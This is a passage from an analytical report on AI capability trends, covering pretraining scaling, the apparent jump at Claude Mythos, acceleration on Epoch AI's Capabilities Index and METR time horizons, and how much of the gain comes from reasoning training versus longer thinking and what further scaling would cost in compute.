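Users in 2025 also compared GPT-4.5 with newer models rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023. According to the reply beneath the forum post, some of those models had perhaps four times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 had only about three times as much as they did. Unlike its competitors, it also had no reasoning training. Next to the original GPT-4, according to the reply, GPT-4.5 was very impressive. In the reply's projection, compute grows at least 1,700-fold from GPT-4 to the systems of 2028 to 2030, and GPT-4.5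 was only about a third of the way along on a logarithmic scale.

### Why larger runs arrive late

According to the same reply, the hardware for bigger models arrives slowly. The largest training systems had about 24,000 chips in 2022 and 100,000 in 2024, and a system under construction in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 in 2026. Since the chips also got faster, total computing speed grew about twelvefold every two years. A developer who gets a new system still needs months for pretraining and more time for post-training. Models released in 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what the systems of 2026 can produce.

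A large model also needs hardware with enough fast memory attached to the chips to hold all its parameters. The reply's guess is that a model like GPT-4.5 has about 7 trillion parameters in total, which take up 7 terabytes at one byte each. The best widely available servers had 1.5 terabytes, so the model would have been spread over at least five of them, which slows it down. Nvidia's newer racks, which only began to arrive in large numbers in 2025, have 13.7 terabytes each, enough for the whole model. Long reasoning and reasoning training both require running the model thousands of times for one answer, so it may not have been practical to turn a model of this size into a reasoning model before those racks arrived.

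Once a stronger base model is practical to use, it should make reasoning training more productive, because more of its attempts succeed and earn a reward. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of sixteen attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time. If a larger model solves it once in 50, the figure is 28%, and a problem that was almost useless for training the smaller model becomes useful. Pretraining and reasoning training are therefore partly complements, and a company that neglects pretraining for long enough will also get less out of reasoning training.

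### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, provided something close to a test of whether pretraining still drives progress. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws mostly on internal benchmarks, so the scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's. For about two years, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen along a nearly straight line. Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

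Anthropic measured the change by fitting one line to the earlier models and another to the recent ones, then comparing the slopes. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three models was used as the break point. The range is wide because there are few models to fit. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, raised the possibility that a faster trend had begun.

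Two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which continued at the old rate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours attributes this to a larger pretrained model. He says Anthropic trained a new model from scratch, bigger than any before, and got the one-time improvement that scaling laws predict. Citing "word on the street", he says it has about five times as many parameters as the earlier Opus models, but this is unconfirmed. Even if the figure is right, the pretraining compute would still be uncertain, because five times the parameters means five times the compute with the same amount of text, and 25 times if the text grew in proportion.

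Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, provide evidence of both the jump and the return to trend. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each card, so scores are comparable only within a column of this table.

| Model | June 2026 card | July 2026 card | September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
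| Claude Opus 5 | | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | | 162.0 |

In June, Anthropic reasoned that if Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further above the earlier trend line than Mythos Preview was. Instead, the two models were about equally far above it. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, although it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

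The June comparison was weak on its own. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in two months, and a doubled rate would have produced about five, but the 95% interval around its score was eight points wide. The later models strengthen the conclusion. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was still about as far above the old trend line as the others. Anthropic concluded that the jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". METR did see signs of above-trend gains in one kind of AI research task, speeding up the training of a small model, but thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 specifically for similar tasks.

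The cause is harder to establish than the pattern. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers and kept the details secret. It didn't mention the model's size when discussing the index. This doesn't contradict Wiblin, because the advances may have made a larger pretraining run worthwhile, but they may also have had nothing to do with size.

Claude Opus 5, from July, makes size alone a less convincing explanation. Mythos is reportedly larger than the Opus models, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both stayed on the old trend. Opus 5, however, scored as high as Mythos 5. Anthropic did not see a further change of slope in this result but called the evidence inconclusive. If Opus 5 is about as large as earlier Opus models, something besides its own size put it above the old trend.

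One possible explanation is distillation, in which Anthropic would have trained Opus 5 on the outputs of a Mythos model. The large pretraining run would then have contributed to both models, but Opus 5's own training compute wouldn't include it. A year earlier, Epoch AI had asked whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that wrote its training data. The other possible explanation is that Anthropic first used its new methods in Mythos and later applied them to Opus, in which case size may have mattered less than Wiblin thinks.

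Wiblin expects similar jumps from other companies whenever one trains a new largest model, perhaps every year or two. He estimates that Mythos brought six months of progress in three, a gain of three months. The blog post's title implies a gain of more than six months. A three-month jump every two years would make average progress about 13% faster than the trend between jumps, and a six-month jump every year would make it 50% faster. Forecasters should add this speedup to the old trend only if that trend didn't already include such jumps.

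### Should a stall lengthen timelines?

In mid-2025, before any of this evidence appeared, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argued that people who believed in the stall should revise their forecasts consistently. Many people came to expect AGI soon because larger pretraining runs kept exceeding expectations. If they now think those runs have stopped delivering, they should move their dates much later again. The post compares this with Newton's third law, since if a piece of evidence shifts a forecast one way, its opposite should shift it equally far back.

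Under probability theory, the two shifts must cancel out when weighted by how likely each outcome seemed, but they don't have to be equal. Take a forecaster who is 80% sure that pretraining will keep delivering. She gives AGI by 2030 a 45% chance if it does and 20% if it doesn't, which makes 40% overall. Good news about pretraining raises her estimate by five points, and news of a stall lowers it by 20. So the more confident someone was in pretraining, the further a stall should move their forecast, and further than the post's rule implies. But models would keep the abilities they have already gained from pretraining, which is one reason the post doesn't recommend going back to the dates people forecast before scaling took off. The post also acknowledges that algorithms and longer thinking have turned out to be more powerful than people expected.

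One commenter replied that pretraining only needs to scale until reinforcement learning can turn base models into automated AI researchers, which can then find the remaining improvements. The post's author partly accepted this but still thought a large revision was due.

How much a stall in pretraining matters depends on how far AI is from being able to automate AI research. Suppose reasoning training is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, and pretraining stalls at ten times GPT-4's compute. Together they are equivalent to 100 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. If automating AI research takes that much, the stall came too late to matter. If it takes 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, a hundredfold gap remains, and the forecast date depends on how quickly better algorithms and more reasoning training can close it. Another commenter, who agreed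 with the post, doubted that post-training would scale as dependably as pretraining had, because reinforcement learning has often been unstable and hard to apply to more complex tasks.

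## Did progress speed up, and how much of the gain came from longer thinking?

Even if pretraining stalled, the best models improved faster than before. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but about every three to four months when measured from 2023 or 2024. The index seems to have started rising faster five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which complicates the obvious explanation that reasoning models caused the speedup. Much of these models' advantage on benchmarks also comes from writing far longer answers.

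### Readings of the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models on about 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. For each model they fitted the formula

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Kwa's model of AI research. The formula gives a 50% success rate when t equals h, so h is the model's time horizon.

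Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to log h against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust the slope more than any single horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for AI lengthen every model's horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, which was further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006) and an early hint of faster growth.

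Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *Old/New*, Poleg's collection of charts, gives METR's fitted doubling times for models up to April 2026. In January, when it revised its tasks, METR (2026) published figures for models released since 2024.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4× | Kwa and colleagues |
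| All models to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8× | Poleg |
| Since 2023, to April 2026 | 129 days | 7× | Poleg |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10× | METR |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17× | METR |

Much of the difference comes from the start date. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's original results, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had one of 6.6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 171 days on average counting from GPT-4, and every 109 days counting from GPT-4 Turbo. A trend that starts in 2024 looks steeper because it leaves out the previous year, when the horizon barely grew.

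The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. Over a year, a doubling time of 109 days makes the horizon about ten times as long, while one of 89 days makes it about 17 times as long.

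### Dating the change

The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes nothing about how abilities grow over time, so it doesn't build in any acceleration. To look for one, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

In the model, scores rise by b points per year before the breakpoint, date τ, and by b + c points per year after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for τ and fitted a, b and c by least squares for each one. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with scores rising by 8.3 points per year before it and 15.5 after.

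A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more numbers to adjust, so statisticians apply a penalty for each extra number. On one measure that does this (AIC), the evidence favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1, and on a stricter one (BIC) by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. For 17 data points, that is fairly good evidence that the trend changed.

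The size and date of the change are less certain. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, just after that interval ends. Taken literally, the interval implies that reasoning models came too late to cause the acceleration.

But the formula can't represent a sudden jump, because its two segments have to meet. If reasoning models lifted scores all at once, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump, because the steeper segment has to rise gradually to the new level. In a later analysis, from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and another to other models, which gained 6. On the day of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines meet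 in about February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. A method that forces the lines to meet could therefore put the bend in early 2024 even if reasoning models caused the entire speed-up.

The time-horizon data support a later date. Epoch AI looked for a similar change in these data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, one month after o1-preview was released. It cautions that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

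### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the explanation more directly. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the index, METR's horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, used it to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. Curves that merely follow the quirks of past data do badly on this test.

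Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the result doesn't establish a precise growth rate. Companies also now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. The researchers checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive records, and their broad conclusions held.

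WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

"Reasoning model" is also an imprecise label. Within a few months, companies did more reinforcement learning, used more compute on each answer and had models write out their reasoning, so a comparison of trends can't separate the effects of these changes.

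The claim that progress sped up depends on a slower trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, but their gains were uneven. In Epoch AI's data, the best score among these models was 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is a gain of 0.3 points in the first year and 11 in the second. The faster pace began before o1-preview, with a gain of 3.5 points between the end of February and 20 June 2024, which is also about 11 points a year.

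Ordinary models were already improving quickly when reasoning models arrived, at about 11 points a year in that second year. Reasoning models raised the rate to about 14 points a year, on top of the initial jump. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 120.8 to 130.1, so the flat year may be partly a measurement error, and the last few ordinary models may have been trained on text written by reasoning models.

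The share of today's ability that a forecaster attributes to reasoning depends on the choice of baseline. The fitted line for ordinary models reaches about 145 when extended to September 2026, while growth of 11 points a year from GPT-4.5 reaches about 154. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra, released that month, a score of 166. That is 21 points above the first baseline, or about 18 months of progress at the recent rate, and 12 points above the second, or about ten months.

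Astra's score is also close to the 165.3 that the reasoning line gives for early September, even though Epoch AI fitted that line only to models released up to June. The faster trend on the index has therefore held for two years, with no sign of slowing or speeding up again. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Bayesian model replaced the index's earlier method in November 2026, so newer scores may not be comparable with these.

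Progress at Anthropic may have sped up a second time. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. If the estimate is right, the arrival of reasoning models two years earlier would not fully explain the speedup.

### The choice of benchmarks

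The acceleration is best documented in mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's index is broader, with 59 benchmarks, but six of the 13 that Epoch AI runs itself are sets of mathematics problems. The measured acceleration might be smaller if the index gave more weight to other kinds of work. Scores already differ between fields, with Astra at 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

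The scale itself is also a problem. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a point depends on the statistical model. "Almost twice as fast" therefore describes only the scores, and a different but equally reasonable scale could make the bend sharper or flatter. The post adds that the models themselves largely shape the benchmarks. For example, benchmark designers often choose tasks that current models do poorly on, and companies then train on similar ones.

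Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they are measured in minutes of human work. But researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, which is also a choice and makes a constant doubling time look like steady progress.

### Before and after reasoning training

Another way to measure the effect is to compare a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from. This excludes most of the other progress made over the same years. The table below uses Epoch AI's index scores and its record of horizons on METR's original tasks.

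| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) → o1 | 129.4 → 142.7 | 9 → 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134.3 → 141.8 | 30 → 56 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 18 → 27 minutes |

The horizon grew by about two doublings for OpenAI, one for Anthropic and half a doubling for DeepSeek. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, these gains equal between 4 and 15 months of progress. The intervals around the individual horizons are wide, and for DeepSeek's two models they overlap heavily. DeepSeek's gain may also look small because, according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

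Kwa and colleagues also read through a sample of failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1. In 12 of its 31 failed attempts, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-4. Since o1 solved more of the tasks, its failures were on harder ones, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect fewer repeated mistakes from training that rewards a model for recovering from them.

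### What the gain was worth in pretraining compute

In 2025 Epoch AI expressed o1's improvement over GPT-4o in a unit that forecasters can use, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The researchers plotted the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on one benchmark against their training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They then used the curve to estimate the compute an ordinary model would need to reach o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

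Suppose the curve passes through 50% at 1 unit of compute and 75% at 10 units. If the reasoning version of a 1-unit model scores 75%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10.

At its high thinking setting, o1 gained about as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, as an ordinary model would from nine times the training compute. The reasoning models in the study probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they came from. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4o's training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nine times that is 3.4 × 10²⁶, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1 on the index, so a pretraining run of roughly that size did not match o1 overall.

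For Claude, Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. On these benchmarks, that plausibly exceeds the gain from the Transformer, the design behind all modern language models. The estimates vary a lot even for one model. With its largest thinking allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME mathematics exam as on GPQA Diamond.

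The fitted curve attributes all the improvement in later GPT models to compute, although they also had better algorithms. This makes compute look more effective than it is, so matching o1 seems to take less of it and the gain looks too small. The method also leaves out the extra compute the reasoning model spends on each answer. This makes the training gain look too large, because part of it comes from longer thinking.

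Reasoning models showed almost no gain on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a benchmark of creative fiction. Epoch AI suggests that this is because such tasks are harder to check automatically or depend more on understanding images. That explanation doesn't always hold, since reasoning models did do better on another benchmark that uses images, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 at generating creative answers to open-ended questions. About 10% of the benchmarks in the comparison showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. But benchmarks mostly consist of questions with clear answers, so the share of ordinary work that gained little could be much larger.

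### Dividing the gain

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Epoch AI could estimate how much of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from training and how much from longer thinking. Epoch AI attributed the improvement without extended thinking to training, and the further improvement with it to longer thinking. The two were about equal on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

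But Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so the part of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to training includes some that came from longer thinking. Toby Ord corrected for this in October 2025, using the same data and assumption about the two models.

He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the length of its answers on a logarithmic axis, and the points lay close to a straight line. He then used that line to estimate the model's score at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer length. The difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, with answer length held equal. The rest of the increase, with answers up to 30 times longer, is the gain from longer thinking.

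| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord notes in the follow-up essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a hundredfold increase in answer length typically raises a model's score on such benchmarks from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. At this rate, answers 2.5 times as long add about 12 points, so the extra length that Epoch AI's division left out can matter a great deal.

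Scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, as a straight line eventually would, and some of the mock AIME scores were near 0%. Ord therefore also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain at equal answer length was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

### How far the division holds

The calculation uses one pair of models from one company. If Anthropic also improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ways other than reasoning training, the gain from reasoning training at equal length was even smaller, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. But developers may have already trained the ordinary model on written-out reasoning, as DeepSeek did with V3, in which case the comparison would understate what such training contributes.

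A more basic difficulty is that the effects of training and length depend on each other. To divide the gain fully, we would need a fourth measurement, the ordinary model's score when it writes answers 30 times as long. The extra length would probably add little, since even a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that length alone would have added 4 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the mock AIME. Then whichever we count first, training or length, contributes 4 of the 49 points, and the other contributes 45.

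Ord recognises that reinforcement learning made the longer chains useful. The order in which he counts the gains suits a question about running costs, but it doesn't show that the training was unimportant or that a developer could have got most of the gain without it. The useful conclusion for a forecast is that the first reasoning models reached their best scores only at a much higher cost per answer.

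The division also covers only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In his follow-up, Ord compared later generations using OpenAI's charts. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on two other benchmarks. If scores rise 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, reaching the same score with a third of the tokens is equivalent to gaining about 14 points at the same length, which is more than any equal-length gain in the first generation.

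Later progress therefore seems to have relied less on longer answers alone. It is harder to tell how much of it came from additional reasoning training, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model and other parts of the training.

### Progress without long reasoning

If models also improve at answering quickly, progress depends less on how long they can think. The trend line for non-reasoning models can't show whether that improvement has continued since early 2025, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. But some companies have kept releasing quick versions of their models, and the same data includes those versions' scores.

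In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B. The "Thinking" version scored 144.8 on the index, and the "Instruct" version, which skips the long reasoning stage, scored 139.0. Long reasoning added about six points here, or five months of progress at the recent rate. Kimi K2, another model without that stage, scored 140.6 in the same month, three points more than GPT-4.5 had in February. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed for quick answers, reached 143.6 in May 2026.

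From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 Instant, scores rose about 6 points in 14 months, or 5 a year, well below the 14 a year for the best reasoning models. The full GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, about 15 points above the Instant version, while the gap between Alibaba's two versions was only six points. The larger gap isn't clear evidence that long reasoning has become more valuable, because OpenAI may have made the Instant version smaller to save money, in which case the gap reflects size as well as thinking time. The Instant version may also not be the best a company could do with short answers, because companies now put most of their effort into reasoning models.

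These scores don't isolate what a model can do without written reasoning. A quick version can still work through a problem in its answer, and developers can train it on text from a slower model. A stricter test would make the model give its final answer immediately, on problems that take people different amounts of time to solve. If newer models could solve steadily longer problems this way, each step of written reasoning would probably achieve more too, and time horizons could keep growing even if the reasoning got no longer. If they hardly improved on this test, further progress would depend more on long reasoning and on training that makes better use of it.

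## How much further can reasoning training be scaled?

OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 only four months after o1. At that pace, the compute would grow a thousandfold a year, which no company can keep up for long. How much longer reasoning training can drive progress depends on how fast developers can add compute and how much each addition improves the model.

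### Fast growth from a small base

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI used two growth rates to estimate when the fast growth in compute for reasoning training would have to end. That compute had been growing tenfold every few months, while the total compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Reasoning training can outgrow the total only until it makes up a large share of it.

The date when reasoning training catches up with the largest training runs depends on how much compute it already used, and developers had published little about that. Josh You relied mostly on DeepSeek's R1. Its reasoning training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and the model generated some 2 trillion tokens in the process. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 170 times as much as R1's reasoning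 stage. If reasoning training grows tenfold every four months and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year. A 170-fold gap would close in about 11 months, and a thousandfold gap in 15. Josh You expected reasoning training to catch up within about a year, after which progress in reasoning models might slow.

The 20% figure is uncertain. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. But when the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year, even a fivefold error in the starting point moves the date the gap closes by only about three and a half months.

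Josh You also looked at two models that used much less compute for reasoning training. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both did well on benchmarks, but they had first learned from text written by other companies' reasoning models, so they are poor evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

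### The forecast against 2026

xAI seems to have got there first. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reasoning training and pretraining took about the same amount of compute. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached this point but were probably close. The clearest statement from 2026 comes from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model, and post-training then used more compute than pretraining had. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor puts the share of compute that went into additional training and reinforcement learning at 85%. Cursor starts from open models whose pretraining probably cost far less than the largest runs, so it could reach parity on a much smaller budget.

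You's timing therefore looks about right, at least for the companies that have published anything. The possible slowdown is less evident. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily at about 14 points a year from the first reasoning models until September 2026.

The largest companies may have reached parity later than xAI did, in which case a slowdown might not show yet. Other sources of progress may also have taken over. One is better data and algorithms, which You himself allowed might have caused more of the early gains than compute did. Another is larger base models. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and has since fixed its problems with pretraining. If so, OpenAI got 18 months of gains from post-training alone and can now add gains from pretraining again.

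Total compute may also be growing more slowly than You assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. This figure describes installed hardware, not the largest training run, but training runs can't grow faster than the hardware indefinitely.

### What a tenfold increase buys

In October 2025 Ord used OpenAI's two o1 charts to compare reasoning training with longer thinking. Each chart covers a hundredfold range of compute. In one, the AIME score rises from about 20% to 80% with longer thinking, the usual 30 points for each factor of ten. In the other, 100 times as much reasoning training raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten. Ord treats the second slope as half the first. Going from 20% to 80% then requires

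- longer thinking: 60 ÷ 30 = 2 factors of ten, or 100×
- reasoning training: 60 ÷ 15 = 4 factors of ten, or 10,000×

The rounding matters here, because the slope determines an exponent. With 16.5 points instead of 15, the requirement is about 4,300×.

A chart from the launch of o3 supports the estimate. As reasoning training increased 10,000-fold, from early versions of o1 to the final o3, the score on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per factor of ten.

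If the slope is half as steep, ten times more reasoning training should improve scores about as much as letting the model think roughly three times (√10) as long. This fits the finding that o3, which had ten times as much reasoning training as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. If SemiAnalysis is right that the two models share a base model, few other differences should affect the comparison. GPT-5 reduced token use by a similar proportion relative to o3, which would fit another tenfold increase, but OpenAI hasn't said how much reasoning training GPT-5 received.

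Ord thinks the returns to reasoning training are low because the model gets only one signal per attempt, while in pretraining it gets one for every token. He estimates that reasoning training provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

### From ten thousand to a million

Ord estimates how much reasoning training would match a step between GPT generations, or a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. He assumes that this increase is equivalent to using 1,000 times more inference compute. Reasoning training needs twice as many factors of ten as inference to achieve the same gain, so matching the step would require six factors of ten instead of three, a millionfold increase.

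Ord cites two sources for the exchange rate. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex. He varied how many possible continuations each version examined before a move. On a nine-by-nine board, a version with ten times more training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to about 15 × 15 = 225 times as much search, not 1,000.

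Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared five techniques, including search, repeated attempts and written chains of thought. For tasks involving step-by-step reasoning, they expected two to three extra factors of ten in inference compute to replace about two in training compute. Ord's figure is the top of that range. In an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he gave a wider range, saying that ten times more inference is often worth between half a factor of ten and a full factor of ten in pretraining.

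| Exchange rate from | Inference worth 100× pretraining | Reasoning training worth 100× pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 225× | about 50,000× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 100× to 1,000× | 10,000× to 1,000,000× |
| Forethought | 100× to 10,000× | 10,000× to 100,000,000× |

Evidence from language models supports the lower figures. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a model trained with 10²⁵ operations needs about 111,000 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One trained with a tenth of the compute needs 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. If the smaller training run also produced a smaller model, each token takes less compute, so the ratio in inference compute is below 14.

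The rate at which training and inference compute can replace each other varies, though. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex experiment, the rate almost reversed near perfect play, where it took 1.6 orders of magnitude more training compute to replace 1.1 orders of magnitude of search compute. For problems whose solutions are easy to check automatically, such as programs with tests, they thought five or six orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute.

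Jones's result is also an odd basis for an estimate about pretraining, because AlphaZero has no pretraining and learns entirely by reinforcement learning. In Hex, ten times more reinforcement learning had the same effect as 15 times more search, whereas in OpenAI's charts it had the same effect as only three times more thinking. So reinforcement learning doesn't always scale badly. A Hex program can practice without limit and gets an exact result after every game, and language models rarely have both advantages.

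### The bill after parity

Reasoning training has been worthwhile so far, even with low returns, because it started so small. The table holds pretraining compute fixed at 1, and each row has ten times as much reasoning training as the one above. The last two columns show how long a developer would wait for its total compute to grow by that much, at You's rate and at the slower rate of hardware growth.

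| Reasoning training | Total | Increase in total | Wait at 4× a year | Wait at 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× | 1 month | 1 month |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× | 15 months | 21 months |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× | 19 months | 28 months |

If Ord's slope holds, each tenfold increase in reasoning-training compute brings roughly the same improvement. Going from o1 to o3 may have raised total training compute by only about 9%. Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by almost ten. An improvement that OpenAI once made in four months would then take well over a year, unless better methods reduced the compute it needed.

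A gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations looks infeasible from reasoning training alone. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. By Ord's calculation, the millionfold increase required would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of the same size and using the world's entire electricity production for five years. Jones's exchange rate lowers the requirement to a 50,000-fold increase, but that would still take nearly eight years at fourfold growth a year, compared with a little over three for a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Ord expected 10 or 100 times more reasoning training to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which further scaling would be expensive.

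### Better methods and a steeper curve

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply from February 2026, accepts part of this argument. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often costs less than more reasoning training. But reasoning training also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before, including many of METR's. Comparing slopes on one exam leaves those tasks out.

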